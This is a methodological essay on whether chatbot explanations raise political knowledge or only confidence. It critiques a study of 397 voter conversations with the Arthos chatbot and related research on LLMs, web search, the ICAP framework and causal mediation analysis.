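Shiri Melumad and Jin Ho Yun support the concern about knowledge but not the one about confidence. In *Experimental Evidence of the Effects of Large Language Models Versus Web Search* (2025), they report seven experiments with 10,462 participants. They argue that people gain shallower knowledge from a chatbot's summary than from a web search, even when the main facts are the same, because people who search have to find and combine sources themselves.

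Participants learned about a topic using either a chatbot or web search, then wrote advice on it. In *Learning With AI Falls Short Compared to Old-Fashioned Web Search*, Melumad reports that chatbot users put less effort into their advice, which was shorter, less factual and more generic. In one experiment, 1,501 other people rated the advice without knowing which tool its writer had used. The raters found the chatbot users' advice less helpful, less informative and less trustworthy, according to the library news site infoDOCKET (2025).

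The chatbot users also felt that they had learned less. If fluent summaries made people overestimate their knowledge more than search does, the chatbot users would probably have felt that they had learned at least as much as the search users. But search may inflate confidence too, so the comparison doesn't show that either group judged its knowledge accurately. Advice is also an imperfect test of knowledge, because people who make less effort may leave out things they know.

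Yu and Karatoprak Ersen did not find that chatbot users felt they had learned less. In the US and India experiment, chatbot users felt they had learned more, despite being worse at recognizing misinformation. The kind of knowledge may matter. infoDOCKET describes Melumad and Yun as concerned with knowledge of how to do things, and Rozenblit and Keil found no illusion of understanding for procedures. People may more readily notice that they don't know how to do something than that they can't explain a law's effects.

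None of these comparisons varied how much the chatbot explained. Melumad and Yun's theory is about the work a summary takes away from the reader, so a longer summary would not necessarily solve the problem.

### Confidence that people have earned

People should become more confident when they learn something, so a rise in confidence is not a fault in itself. Confidence often reflects knowledge. In *How causal information affects decisions*, people answered questions about health and then rated their confidence. On a question about diabetes, the odds of being right were nearly six times as high for people who were very confident as for those who were somewhat confident. Very confident people also did better on a question about weight, but that difference could have been due to chance.

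Suppose a voter answers 40% of questions about air quality correctly before a chatbot conversation, with an average confidence of 50%. Afterwards they answer 60% correctly, with an average confidence of 70%. Their confidence has risen by 20 points, but they are still overconfident by 10 points because their score rose by the same amount. If they had answered only 45% correctly after the conversation, the same rise in confidence would have left them overconfident by 25 points. Because the confidence ratings are the same in both cases, researchers need the test scores to distinguish them.

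Overconfidence can also shrink while confidence stays the same. Dolan (2026), in *People with the least political knowledge tend to be the most overconfident*, describes research in which people who knew least about politics tended to overrate their knowledge most. If a chatbot taught such people some facts without making them surer, their confidence would become better justified. Part of the pattern Dolan describes may be a statistical artefact, though. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* attributes some apparent overestimation to regression to the mean. People who have bad luck on a test score below their real knowledge and so look more overconfident than they are.

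A survey in *Explaining public understanding of the concepts of climate change* shows that self-ratings alone can be a poor measure of knowledge. More than 70% of participants initially said they could explain climate change, and more than 70% said the same of healthy nutrition. When the researchers asked them to pick the correct definition and explanation from lists of three, at least 63% succeeded for nutrition but only 41% did for climate change. So at least about three in ten participants said they could explain climate change but then failed to recognize the right answers.

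The test also has to cover what people rated. Rozenblit and Keil's procedure includes a question that only someone who knows the mechanism can answer. Silk-Eglit and Kurtz, for example, asked how pulling the handle of an air pump draws air into the chamber. A political version could ask how replacing diesel buses would reduce soot, and what else might have reduced it.

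## The view that learning depends on what the user does

If learning depends on what users do, two people can learn different amounts from the same chatbot explanation. Suppose two voters read about how a clean-bus law reduced soot. One reads to the end and closes the window, while the other stops halfway to ask whether a wet winter could have had the same effect, then tries to put the argument in their own words. On this view, the second voter will probably learn more.

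People who take this view can accept that explanations inform some users and leave others feeling surer without having learned much. They expect the outcome to depend on how much effort each user puts into understanding the explanation, and they doubt that a longer or more detailed one can replace that effort.

### Learning by working on an explanation

This view comes from research on education. Chi and Wylie (2014), in *The ICAP Framework*, sort what learners visibly do into four modes. Passive learners read or listen. Active learners also handle the material, for example by underlining it. Constructive learners produce something new, such as an explanation in their own words, and interactive learners do this in discussion with a partner. Chi and Wylie predict that people learn more with each step from passive to interactive.

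By this scheme, a voter who reads six paragraphs about clean buses is passive, and one who copies the main dates into a notebook is active. A voter who asks whether rain could explain the cleaner air is constructive, because they have thought of a cause the chatbot did not mention. If the voter and the chatbot then go back and forth over the evidence, the conversation is interactive. Chatbots make this easy, but users can also just read.

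*Putting ICAP to the test* explains why passive learning is ranked low. People who only take information in are thought to store it in isolated pieces, and may recall it only in the same context or when something prompts them. A voter who had only read about the buses might pick the right answer on a multiple-choice test about them, but have trouble judging a proposal for electric taxis.

A ready-made explanation can even hinder learning if it replaces thinking that the learner would have benefited from. *Exploring The Interaction-Outcome Paradox* (Divekar, Guerra and colleagues, 2025) cites research on mathematics teaching by Bastani and colleagues, in which students used ChatGPT as a "crutch" and their skills suffered when they lost access to it.

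In *Questioning central assumptions of the ICAP framework*, Thurn, Edelsbrunner and colleagues (2023) argue that nobody can reliably tell from a learner's behaviour how hard they are thinking. A student who copies examples from the board looks active but may not be thinking about them, and may learn less than a student who looks passive while listening to the teacher explain why the examples matter.

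Thurn and colleagues also find the evidence for the ranking thin. In one experiment that supporters cite, with 42 engineering students, the interactive and constructive modes gave similar results, and there was no passive group. In another, with 120 students, the passive group had to read a text aloud, which made it harder to reread difficult passages. Beginners also often do better with more guidance. Thurn and colleagues cite work by Ziegler and colleagues in which sixth-graders learned more algebra from direct instruction than from carefully designed materials they worked through themselves. A voter who knows nothing about air quality may likewise need a good explanation before they can ask useful questions.

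### How the 397 conversations took place

Furniturewala and colleagues looked for signs of this kind of work in 397 political conversations. Of these, 305 were with people in the United States, 195 in English and 110 in Spanish, and 92 were in English with people in India. The 152 participants averaged between two and three conversations each. The researchers randomly assigned them an issue, such as crime, air quality or unemployment, and a political party whose position on it they would discuss.

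The chatbot, Arthos, ran on Llama 3.1 70B, a language model that Meta released in 2024. It had to rely on news articles that the researchers supplied. They instructed it to explain each concept and why it mattered, then ask two open-ended questions about what to discuss next. If a user's reply was short or vague, it had to ask another question to prompt them to say more. After five turns, it had to summarize the discussion and offer to end it.

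These instructions probably shaped what users did. Users wrote an average of 5.4 messages per conversation in the US English group, 4.7 in the Spanish group and 4.5 in India, so a typical conversation ended at about the point where the chatbot offered to stop. A chatbot that keeps asking open-ended questions may also prompt users to reflect more than an ordinary one would. People who ask ChatGPT about politics at home may put in less effort than the people in this study.

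One sample question from the knowledge test asks what seemed contradictory about President Biden's environmental policy, and offers four answers:

- that he focused on both climate action and fossil fuel independence
- that he supported cutting pollution but also increasing plastic production
- that he promoted renewable energy but raised taxes on solar products
- that he pursued climate policies without supporting electric vehicles

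The first is correct. This question comes closer to asking for a reason than most other samples do, although someone could still answer it by remembering a phrase from an article. Another sample question refers to the "2024 midterm elections", but 2024 was a presidential election year, so the researchers missed at least one mistake.

Users may also have been able to pick up answers just by reading. The paper describes the chatbot as a tutor that does not directly supply answers. But the chatbot's instructions, printed in the paper's appendix, only forbid it to reveal the list of questions, and they tell it to explain the concepts the questions cover.

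### Turning conversations into numbers

To relate the conversations to the test scores and ratings, the researchers turned each transcript into numbers. They measured the chatbot's side mainly by the explanatory ratio, and the user's side with LIWC (Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count), a program that counts how many words fall into each category of its dictionary. Its "insight" category, for example, includes "realize", "understand" and "think".

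The researchers used six of these categories: insight, causes, certainty, tentativeness, differences, and discrepancies between how things are and how they might be. The six counts tended to rise and fall together, so they combined them into one score for cognitive engagement. Words expressing doubt and words expressing certainty both raise the score, which is meant to capture how much effort people put into thinking, whatever they conclude.

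A program that counts words is quick and consistent, but it cannot distinguish between different uses of a word. In one conversation in the supplement to *Chatbot-guided Search delivers Low-Relevance News and can exacerbate Gender Gaps*, an experiment with the same chatbot, the user signs off with "I think that about wraps things up". The program would count "think" as insight, as it would "understand" in "I don't understand".

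Such accidents matter more because users typed so little. The paper's totals work out at about 12 words per user message, or about 60 in a typical conversation, so a single extra "think" would raise the share of insight words by more than one and a half percentage points. (The totals themselves are puzzling. The paper gives 4,286 user messages, more than twice what its averages imply for 397 conversations, so the figure may include conversations outside the analysis.)

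Thurn and colleagues' objection to judging learners by their behaviour therefore also applies to what learners type. A voter can think hard about the buses and type "ok", or write a long message full of "maybe" and "because" without understanding much.

The researchers also counted messages that expressed confusion or asked for help. Their paper does not explain how they found these messages, but they may have used GPT-4o's labels, described in the supplement, which include a "Confusion/Help-Seeking" category. When the researchers compared these labels with those of human annotators, the annotators had also put every message GPT-4o placed in that category there, and GPT-4o had found about 83% of the messages the annotators placed in it.

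The help-seeking category includes messages that express doubt without asking for anything, such as the supplement's example "I'm not sure, but California is expensive right now". Most "why" questions have their own category, so a voter who asked why soot had fallen would usually not count as seeking help. Another of the supplement's examples, "I'm not sure I understand what Project 2025 really means", would count as help-seeking and also, because it contains "understand", as insight.

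### Mediation: what comes between explanation and learning

Mediation is a statistical account in which one thing affects another through a third. For example, a chatbot's more detailed explanations might prompt users to reflect, and reflecting might make them feel surer.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that users become 5 points more confident when the chatbot explains more. They also use three more insight words, the measure of reflection, and among people who receive the same amount of explanation, each extra insight word goes with one more point of confidence. The indirect effect through reflection is then 3 × 1 = 3 points. The other 2 points are the direct effect, which does not pass through measured reflection. In general, the total effect is *c* + *ab*, where *a* is the effect of explanation on reflection, *b* is the association between reflection and confidence at a given amount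 of explanation, and *c* is the direct effect.

Furniturewala and colleagues tested whether the explanatory ratio was linked to confidence through insight words, and to knowledge through the cognitive engagement score. They did not assign users to richer or poorer explanations, so "effect" here means a statistical link that may not be causal.

| Outcome | Measured in between | Total effect | Indirect effect |
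|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence change | Insight words | z = 4.58 | z = 2.06 |
| Knowledge gain | Cognitive engagement | z = -1.64 (p = .10) | z = -2.25 |

A z value is an estimate divided by its standard error, a measure of the estimate's uncertainty. If there were no real link, values further from zero than about 1.96 would occur less than 5% of the time. The z values therefore measure how clearly each link can be distinguished from chance, but not how large it is.

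People became more confident when more of the chatbot's output was explanation, which is the clearest of the four results. Insight words accounted for part of this link, though that part was only just statistically significant. Leaving the direct effect of explanation out of the model made the fit much worse (the difference was 18.35, where anything above 3.84 is significant). So among users who wrote similar shares of insight words, those who received more explanation still tended to become surer. This would be expected if explanations raise confidence without making people think, although users may also have reflected without typing words that LIWC counts.

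Both z values for knowledge are negative. A higher explanatory ratio was indirectly associated, through engagement, with a smaller knowledge gain. The total effect was also negative, but not clearly different from zero. Furniturewala and colleagues do not comment on the signs, and they write that explanatory richness "contributes to learning" by shaping how engaged people are.

Leaving out the direct effect of explanations on knowledge made almost no difference to the model's fit (0.41, p = .52). The researchers conclude that explanations affect knowledge "entirely" through engagement, but there could still be a direct effect too small for this comparison to detect.

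The contrast between confidence and knowledge is also less clear than it seems, because the two analyses used different mediators. The researchers chose insight for confidence, reasoning that people judge their understanding by reflecting on it, and engagement for knowledge, reasoning that learning takes effort. But insight is one of the six components of the engagement score, and the researchers do not report whether engagement would account for confidence equally well, or insight for knowledge.

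### Moderation: which users gained

In statistics, moderation means that the size or direction of an effect depends on a third variable, such as who the user is. For example, a longer conversation with a chatbot might help voters who reflect on each answer and have no effect on those who don't.

Furniturewala and colleagues tested for moderation with models that allowed for differences between people, since the same person could take part in several conversations. They started with characteristics such as age, income and ideology, then added the chatbot's features as a group. This improved predictions of confidence change by 22.10 and knowledge gain by 21.41, both somewhat above the 19.68 needed for significance when adding eleven terms. The improvement can't be attributed to explanation alone, because the group also included sentence length, reading difficulty and the number of turns.

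They then tested four combinations, each pairing something that happened in the conversation with something about the user. For each combination, an improvement above 3.84 is significant.

| Outcome | In the conversation | About the user | Improvement in fit | What the researchers found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence change | Help-seeking | Insight | 6.85 | More help-seeking went with larger confidence gains among high-insight users and smaller ones among low-insight users |
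| Confidence change | Help-seeking | Political efficacy | 4.44 | More help-seeking went with larger confidence gains mainly among low-efficacy users, with no effect among high-efficacy users |
| Knowledge gain | Length | Insight | 6.39 | Longer conversations went with larger knowledge gains among high-insight users, with no clear link among low-insight users |
| Knowledge gain | Length | Political efficacy | 5.80 | Longer conversations went with larger knowledge gains among high-efficacy users, with no clear link among low-efficacy users |

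The results for insight fit the idea that learning depends partly on the user's own effort. Among users who wrote reflectively, asking for help was associated with rising confidence, and longer conversations were associated with more learning. Low-insight users who asked for help gained less confidence, but they may have discovered a real gap in their knowledge, as people do when they try to explain how a zipper works, so their smaller gains are not necessarily a bad sign.

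The paper contradicts itself about political efficacy and confidence. In the abstract, Furniturewala and colleagues write that confidence gains depend on how high-efficacy users "experience and resolve uncertainty". That sentence appears in both the first version, from January 2026, and the version published in July. But in the results section, they report that help-seeking mainly benefited low-efficacy users. The results section is the better guide because it describes what the statistical model showed for each group.

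The finding in the results section is also easy to believe. Someone who doubts that they can follow politics may feel much surer once a chatbot clears up a confusion, while someone who already feels capable has less reason to change their view of themselves. It is unclear whether the first person also knows more, since the researchers report the help-seeking results only for confidence.

The results for efficacy are statistically weaker than those for insight. Running four tests increases the chance of a false positive, and a common correction for this raises the significance threshold from 3.84 to about 6.24. Both insight results pass the higher threshold, but neither efficacy result does. The published paper nonetheless has the subtitle "Engagement and Efficacy Matter More Than Explanations".

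The four tests cover help-seeking and the number of turns but not the explanatory ratio, so they can't show whether a richer explanation does more for reflective users than for others. That result would best support the view that learning depends on the user, but the paper doesn't report a test of it. Conversation length is a rough substitute because longer conversations usually contain more explanation, but they also contain more questions from the chatbot and more chances for the user to think.

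### Richer conversation without better learning

If people learn by putting in effort, a tool that gets them to say more should help them learn. Divekar and colleagues found that ChatGPT got people to say more than Google did, but they saw little difference in what people learned.

Twenty university students, most of them studying business subjects, wrote an essay on how either the internet or the power grid works. They then had ten minutes to learn about the topic with one of the tools and wrote the essay again with their notes open. Afterwards they repeated the exercise with the other topic and the other tool. Two science teachers graded the essays without knowing which tool the student had used.

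Students typed about 10.5 words per message to ChatGPT and 5.3 per search on Google, and they used a wider range of words with ChatGPT. They also asked ChatGPT for things they never asked of Google, such as to elaborate or to do something with an earlier answer. The essays improved with both tools, and the overall grades after learning were about the same. Of the seven qualities the teachers graded, only accuracy differed significantly, at 4.08 out of 5 with ChatGPT and 3.60 with Google. This difference may be due to chance, because a test of all seven qualities together was not significant (p = .07).

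Divekar and colleagues call this the "interaction-outcome paradox". They suggest that Google users put their effort into finding and combining sources, while ChatGPT users put it into noticing what they didn't know and asking for it. The Google users visited an average of more than five websites each, and none of the thinking they did there would appear in what they typed.

Some of the richer messages to ChatGPT weren't signs of effort. One student asked it to turn everything it had just told them into "one flowing, cohesive essay". The researchers counted this as a reference to earlier text, one of the behaviours that set ChatGPT users apart, but the student was asking ChatGPT to connect the ideas for them. Students also asked ChatGPT more "how" and "why" questions than they asked Google (41 against 25), but these made up a slightly smaller share of the requests counted for ChatGPT than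 of those counted for Google.

The study had only 20 students, so it could easily have missed a real difference in learning. It also compared two tools, rather than more and less engaged users of the same tool, so the most active ChatGPT users may still have learned the most. Its clearest lesson is that how much people type is not a reliable measure of how much of the work they do themselves.

A small pilot study suggests that people can also be more engaged while asking fewer questions. In *From Passive Consumption to Active Interaction* (2026), eight people studied proofs with a plain chatbot and with an interface that had them work through the explanation using the mouse. They asked fewer questions with the interactive version, so they would probably have scored lower on a measure of engagement based on typed words. Yet they agreed that it involved them more actively than plain text did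 (6.13 out of 7 on average). Their quiz scores also tended to be higher with it, though eight people are far too few to settle the matter.

### An early study with GPT-3

*Conversational AI and equity through assessing GPT-3's communication with diverse social groups* (Chen, Shao and colleagues, 2024) reports on conversations of this kind held before ChatGPT came out. Between December 2021 and February 2022, 3,290 online workers talked to GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI model, about either climate change or the Black Lives Matter movement. Each person had to bring up the topic themselves and exchanged six to twelve rounds of messages with the model.

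Chen and colleagues studied whether the chatbot served different groups equally well. They measured people's attitudes before and after the conversation, and afterwards asked them to rate the chatbot, their satisfaction and their learning experience, and to say whether they would use the chatbot again or recommend it. They write of "learning outcomes", but they did not test what anyone knew.

People who began with the least support for Black Lives Matter rated their learning experience 0.77 points lower than others did on a five-point scale, but their attitudes moved 0.12 points further towards support. Among those who discussed climate change, the people who had been most doubtful about it also liked the chatbot less, and their attitudes moved 0.20 points further than other people's. If a change of attitude counts as learning, both groups learned more than others despite their less favourable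 ratings.

Part of that movement may be regression to the mean, though, because the researchers defined each group as the quarter of people who scored lowest beforehand. Everyone in the study talked to GPT-3, so it had no comparison group for estimating how large that part was.

Chen and colleagues also found that people had better experiences when GPT-3 wrote more, and suggest that longer replies may seem more useful. That would resemble the link between explanation and confidence in the 397 conversations, where people also felt better about what they had read, with no clear sign that they knew more.

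## Can transcripts show that richer explanations cause learning?

The three views first disagree about whether richer explanations make people learn more. If explanations inform people, richer ones should increase learning. If explanations mainly make people feel surer, richer ones should add little to test scores. If learning depends on what users do, richer explanations should mostly help those who work through them. Furniturwala and colleagues had both transcripts and test scores for the 397 conversations, which could help test these predictions, but they did not control how much explanation each person got. Their result for knowledge is also in the opposite direction from their summary of it.

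### A negative indirect effect

Furniturewala and colleagues estimated a negative indirect link between richer explanations and knowledge gain through users' cognitive engagement (z = -2.25). An indirect effect is the product of two links, here from explanation to engagement and from engagement to knowledge gain, so it is negative only when the two links have opposite signs.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that each extra unit of explanation goes with 0.3 units less engagement, and each unit of engagement goes with a knowledge gain 0.4 points larger. The indirect effect is then -0.3 × 0.4 = -0.12, so people who got more explanation engaged less and learned slightly less as a result. If instead more explanation goes with more engagement, and more engagement with smaller gains, the product is 0.3 × -0.4, also -0.12. The indirect effect is the same in both cases, so we can't use it alone to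 determine which one occurred. Furniturewala and colleagues write that the explanatory ratio "significantly predicted" engagement, but don't say whether engagement rose or fell.

If engagement fell, the result fits the view that learning depends on what the user does, since a chatbot that supplies all the reasons may leave users with less to work out. If engagement rose but was associated with smaller gains, the result fits that view less well, because effort would then seem to hinder learning. But the association could have other causes. The engagement score counts words that express doubt, so a confused user who types "maybe" and "not sure" can score highly. People who already know a lot may also write more thoughtfully and have less left to learn.

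In neither case were richer explanations associated with larger gains through engagement. The researchers' statement that richness "contributes to learning" by shaping engagement is therefore hard to reconcile with their estimate, unless "contributes" can also mean reducing learning.

Their data also don't show that explanations affect knowledge "entirely" through engagement. Their conclusion rests on how little the model's fit changed (by 0.41) when they left out the direct path. When two models differ by a single path, the square root of the difference in fit is roughly that path's z value, which here is about 0.64. A 95% interval for the direct effect would therefore run from about 1.3 standard errors on one side of zero to 2.6 on the other.

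The estimated total effect was 1.64 standard errors from zero. If the standard errors of the direct and total effects are about the same size, the interval for the direct effect includes values larger than the estimated total effect, and the test would miss a direct effect as large as that total about 63% of the time.

### A conversation has two authors

The amount of explanation in a transcript depends partly on the person who was talking to the chatbot. This is a larger problem than imprecise estimates, and more precision would not fix it. In *What Is the Causal Effect of a Conversation?*, Fresh and Shin (2026) work out what this means for chatbot experiments.

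They imagine a researcher studying how incivility affects people's attitudes to democratic institutions, who assigns a therapist and an internet troll to the same rude chatbot. The therapist calms the exchange, while the troll escalates it with an insult. Only the troll has a very uncivil conversation, and the traits that made it so may also shape the troll's opinion of democracy. Random assignment to the chatbot therefore doesn't randomize how uncivil the conversation becomes.

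Fresh and Shin distinguish several effects that researchers might study, four of which matter for explanations. In the formulas, Yᵢ is an outcome for person i, such as knowledge gain, Yᵢ(z) is the outcome they would have under condition z, and E[ ] is the average over people. A policy (π) is the set of rules, including instructions and settings, by which a chatbot turns the conversation so far into its next message.

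| Effect | Formula | An example about explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Assignment | E[Yᵢ(z) − Yᵢ(z′)] | Do people learn more when researchers assign them to discuss air quality instead of crime? |
| Policy | E[Yᵢ(π) − Yᵢ(π′)] | Do people learn more from a chatbot with instructions to explain causes than from one with instructions to state bare facts? |
| Feature | E[Yᵢ(d) − Yᵢ(d′)] | Would the same people learn more if 70% of the chatbot's output were explanation instead of 40%? |
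| Dosage | E[Yᵢ(e) − Yᵢ(e′)] | Would the same people learn more from eight turns of explanation than from four? |

The explanatory ratio is a feature, since researchers calculate it from the finished conversation. Conversation length is a dosage here, because Furniturewala and colleagues use the number of turns as a proxy for the user's exposure. The two categories overlap. Fresh and Shin also mention length as a feature, and one of their examples of a dosage is the share of messages that are empathetic, which has the same form as the explanatory ratio. The label makes little difference to the causal question, because Fresh and Shin show that any bias in a feature carries over to the dosage that adds it up.

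Random assignment is enough to estimate the effects of an assignment or a policy, as long as the chatbot follows the same policy throughout and doesn't change how it talks to one participant based on earlier ones. It is generally not enough to estimate the effects of a feature, such as the explanatory ratio, or a dosage, such as the number of turns. The 397-conversation study assigned issues and parties at random, so it could show whether people learn more about one issue than another. But it could not compare policies, because the chatbot had essentially the same instructions in every conversation, and it did not assign the explanatory ratio or the number of turns.

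An answer that gives more reasons may also be longer, contain more facts and sound more expert. Fresh and Shin point out that even when researchers randomize whole messages, a difference in outcomes reflects everything that varies along with the feature of interest. A transcript study has this problem too, and its users also help determine what the chatbot writes.

### The curious user and the struggling user

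Suppose a voter who is curious about air quality asks why soot levels fell, and the chatbot explains the causes. She also reads attentively and would have learned a good deal from a list of facts. Another voter types "ok" and gets shorter, plainer replies. If the curious voter scores higher than the other on the test afterwards, her curiosity may account for both the richer explanations and the higher score.

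Differences between users can produce a sizeable link between richer explanations and learning, even when the explanations have no effect. Suppose half of users are curious and gain 3 points whatever they read, while the other half are incurious and gain 1. If 80% of the curious users but only 20% of the incurious ones have rich conversations, people who had rich conversations gain 2.6 points on average, and people who had plain ones gain 1.4. The 1.2-point difference arises entirely because curious users were more likely to have rich conversations.

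The bias can also run the other way. Suppose a rich explanation adds one point to anyone's gain, but the chatbot explains more to people who are struggling. Without a rich explanation, strugglers gain 1 point and everyone else gains 3. If the two groups are the same size, and 80% of strugglers and 20% of the others have rich conversations, people in rich conversations gain 2.4 points on average and people in plain ones gain 2.6. Rich explanations then look slightly harmful, even though they helped everyone who received one.

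The negative estimates from the 397 conversations therefore don't show that explanations hinder learning, just as positive estimates wouldn't have shown that they help. If a chatbot explained things again to confused users, the estimate could be negative even if the extra explanations helped them.

Statistical controls help only with what researchers have measured. In some of their models, Furniturewala and colleagues controlled for age, gender, income, country, language, ideology and political efficacy, but not for curiosity about the assigned issue. Efficacy may overlap with curiosity, but someone can feel capable of following politics and still find air quality dull. For the mediation analysis, the researchers describe adjusting for repeated conversations by the same person. This makes the margins of error more accurate, but it doesn't correct for curious people getting richer conversations.

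Participants had an average of 2.6 conversations each, so the researchers could also have compared each person's richer conversations with their plainer ones. This would remove the influence of any trait that stays the same across conversations. It would not account for a person being more interested in crime than in air quality, and with so few conversations per person, the estimates would be rough.

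Furniturewala and colleagues acknowledge the problem in their limitations section. They write that their mediation and moderation analyses "remain associative rather than causal", and that explanations and engagement may both vary with user characteristics they did not observe. They are less careful in the abstract, where they describe their aim as identifying the "mechanisms" by which explanations shape knowledge and confidence.

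### What mediation assumes

A claim about a mechanism needs stronger assumptions than a claim about an effect. Imai, Keele and Yamamoto (2010), in *Identification, Inference and Sensitivity Analysis for Causal Mediation Effects*, set out what researchers must assume before they can read the product of two links as a causal effect. Let T be 1 if a voter gets rich explanations and 0 if she gets terse ones. M(t) is how much she would engage in each case, and Y(t, m) is what she would learn with explanations of type t and engagement m. Her indirect effect is

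Y(t, M(1)) − Y(t, M(0)).

With t = 0, this compares two situations in which she gets terse explanations. In one of them she engages as much as she would have done with rich explanations, and in the other as much as she actually would with terse ones. Nobody can observe the first situation, because a voter who gets terse answers reacts to terse answers. Researchers have to infer it from other people, and that is where the assumptions come in. Imai and colleagues call them sequential ignorability and write them in two parts:

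{Y(t′, m), M(t)} ⊥ T, given X = x

Y(t′, m) ⊥ M(t), given T = t and X = x

The symbol ⊥ means "is independent of", and X stands for what the researchers measured about people beforehand. The first line means that among people with the same X, who gets rich explanations is as good as random. The curious voter breaks this condition. The second line means that among people with the same X and the same explanations, engagement is also as good as random. She breaks this condition too, because her curiosity affects both what she types and what she remembers.

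Assigning explanations at random would meet the first condition but not the second. Imai and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment by Nelson, Clawson and Oxley, in which 136 students watched a local newscast about a Ku Klux Klan rally. One version presented the rally as a free speech issue and the other as a threat to public order. The researchers wanted to know whether the version changed students' tolerance of the Klan by changing how much they cared about public order. They could randomly assign the newscast, but not how much students cared. A student's ideology might affect both concern for order and tolerance of the Klan, which would make the newscast appear to work through concern for order even if it didn't. No test on the data can rule this out.

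Imai and colleagues therefore recommend a sensitivity analysis, which measures how much the conclusion depends on assuming that no such hidden influence exists. Furniturewala and colleagues do not report one.

A mediator must also come after the cause and before the outcome, but in a chat, users often ask "why" before the chatbot gives the explanation that supposedly prompted the question. Furniturewala and colleagues added up the chatbot's explanations and the user's words over the whole conversation, so their measures don't show which came first. If engagement prompts explanations as much as explanations prompt engagement, the model has the direction of causation partly wrong.

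The second condition also fails if rich explanations change something else that affects both engagement and learning, such as conversation length. A user who enjoys the explanations may stay for more turns, and so have more to think about and more chances to learn the answers. Imai and colleagues show that controlling for such a variable isn't enough to identify the indirect effect without a further assumption.

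Multiplying the two links also works only if engagement adds the same amount of knowledge whether explanations are rich or terse. If learning depends on what users do, we might expect engagement to add more when explanations are rich, because an engaged user has more to learn from. Suppose rich explanations lower engagement by 0.3, and a unit of engagement adds 0.2 points of knowledge when explanations are terse and 0.6 when they are rich. The indirect effect is then -0.06 using the terse figure and -0.18 using the rich one, and a model that estimates a single number can't show this difference. Imai and colleagues allow for it by adding a term for the combination of explanation and engagement.

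Other methodologists have made similar complaints about mediation analysis in general. In *Yes, but what's the mechanism?*, Bullock, Green and Ha (2010) conclude that analyses of non-experimental data are likely to be biased, and that even experiments face some threats that arise mainly when researchers study mediators. Data Colada, a blog on research methods in the behavioural sciences, describes one such threat. If the mediator that researchers measured is correlated with others that they left out, its estimated effect also reflects theirs. For example, a voter who reads every reply closely probably also types more thoughtful messages. She may learn from the close reading, but the transcript contains only what she typed, so researchers would attribute the learning to her messages.

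*The Failings of Conventional Mediation Analysis and a Design-Based Alternative* reports that such analyses remain routine in social psychology despite decades of criticism from statisticians, and recommends a method based on experimental design instead. Furniturewala and colleagues followed the usual practice of their field and were more open than many about its limits.

### Gains, guesses and repeated tests

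A study of any design can only find links between things it measures well. A knowledge gain is the difference between two test scores, and luck affects both. Suppose two people each know the answers to four of ten questions and guess the other six, with a one-in-four chance of getting each right. Each has an expected score of 5.5. If one gets 7 on the first test, the other gets 4, and neither learns anything, both still have an expected score of 5.5 on the second. On average, the first person will appear to lose 1.5 points and the second to gain 1.5, an effect called regression to the mean.

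Lucky guesses before the chat don't usually create a false link between explanations and learning, because they are unrelated to how the chatbot then explains things. Confidence ratings are a bigger concern, because someone who feels unusually unsure that day may rate their understanding low and then ask the chatbot for help. If the doubt would have passed anyway, their later rating will rise, and asking for help will appear to have caused the increase.

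Guessing also makes real gains look smaller. Learning the answer to a four-option question raises the expected score by only three quarters of a point, because the person would have guessed correctly a quarter of the time. The chance of guessing correctly also varies between questions. Two of the ten sample questions in the paper allow several answers and have two correct options out of four, so someone who picks two at random has a one-in-six chance of getting both.

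People who start with high scores also have less room to improve. A person who knows eight of the ten answers and guesses the rest can expect to score 8.5 and can't gain more than 1.5 points on average, while a person who knows two can expect 4 and could gain 6. If well-informed people also write more reflectively, engagement will be associated with smaller gains even if it helps everyone. Comparing people with similar starting scores would reduce this problem, although guessing makes those scores an imperfect measure of what people knew.

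Participants answered the same questions before and after the conversation, so they knew from the first test what to look for. Someone who has just been asked when the environmental groups endorsed Biden will notice the date if it comes up. Participants may also get better at such tests by their second or third conversation. The analysis has no group that took the tests without the chatbot, so it can't show how much of the average gain came from taking the test twice.

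### A few words from each user

The measures of engagement are even noisier than the test, because a typical conversation contains only about 60 of the user's words.

Suppose that insight words would make up 3% of an average user's writing in the long run, and that most users fall between 2% and 4%. In 60 words, chance alone typically moves the observed share up or down by about 2.2 percentage points, more than twice the typical difference between users. A real link between reflection and confidence would then look only about a sixth as strong as it is. (If the paper's total of 52,081 words covers only the 397 conversations, users typed about 131 words in each, and the link would look nearly a third as strong.)

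In a mediation model, this kind of noise weakens the indirect path and shifts more of the effect to the direct one. This matters for the study's contrast between confidence and knowledge, because the researchers measured reflection differently for each. Explanations seemed to raise confidence largely without reflection, but there the researchers measured reflection by insight words alone. For knowledge they used the composite of six word categories, which rests on more words and is probably less noisy. So the strong direct path to confidence may partly reflect how poorly a few words capture what a user was thinking.

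### What the explanatory ratio may be picking up

In the main text of their paper, Furniturewala and colleagues describe the explanatory ratio only as the proportion of the chatbot's responses devoted to explanation. They don't specify there whether the ratio counts words, sentences or whole messages, or what counts as explanation.

The ratio may also depend on how many questions the chatbot asked. Its instructions called for two open-ended questions, and a typical turn had about 71 words. If two questions took up 24 of those words and the rest was explanation, the ratio, counted in words, would be 66%. With one 12-word question, it would be 83%. Users who face two open-ended questions will probably write more, and more thoughtfully, than users who face one. A high ratio could therefore go with low engagement because the chatbot asked fewer questions, even if the explanation itself discouraged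 no users. In the paper's appendix, the researchers define a measure of how often the chatbot asked questions, but they don't describe holding it constant in the mediation models.

The instructions also kept explanations within a narrow range. The chatbot had to explain every concept, in simple language and short sentences, so few conversations probably lacked explanations or had long ones. We therefore can't learn much about the voter's choice between two bare sentences and six paragraphs by comparing a ratio of 60% with one of 75%. Also, when the researchers don't vary the chatbot's behaviour, the remaining variation comes from the users, the issue, the articles and chance in the model's wording. The more of it that comes from users, the more the curious and struggling voters distort the result.

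### A test tied to the conversation

Test scores may depend more on how much material the chatbot covered than on how well it explained it. Phrases such as "reportedly" and "has been deemed" suggest that the questions come from the same news articles as the chatbot's answers, although Furniturewala and colleagues don't say where they got the content. The chatbot also had to take one concept at a time and offer to stop after five turns, which could limit how much it covered.

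If there are ten questions and the chatbot covers one per turn, a five-turn conversation covers only half of them. It covers fewer if the chatbot spends several turns explaining one subject. A user who spent three turns on why soot fell might understand that subject better than anyone else in the study but gain only one point. Deeper explanations would then be associated with smaller gains, consistent with the minus sign, even if they taught people just as much. Longer conversations would be associated with larger gains, partly because they cover more of the questions.

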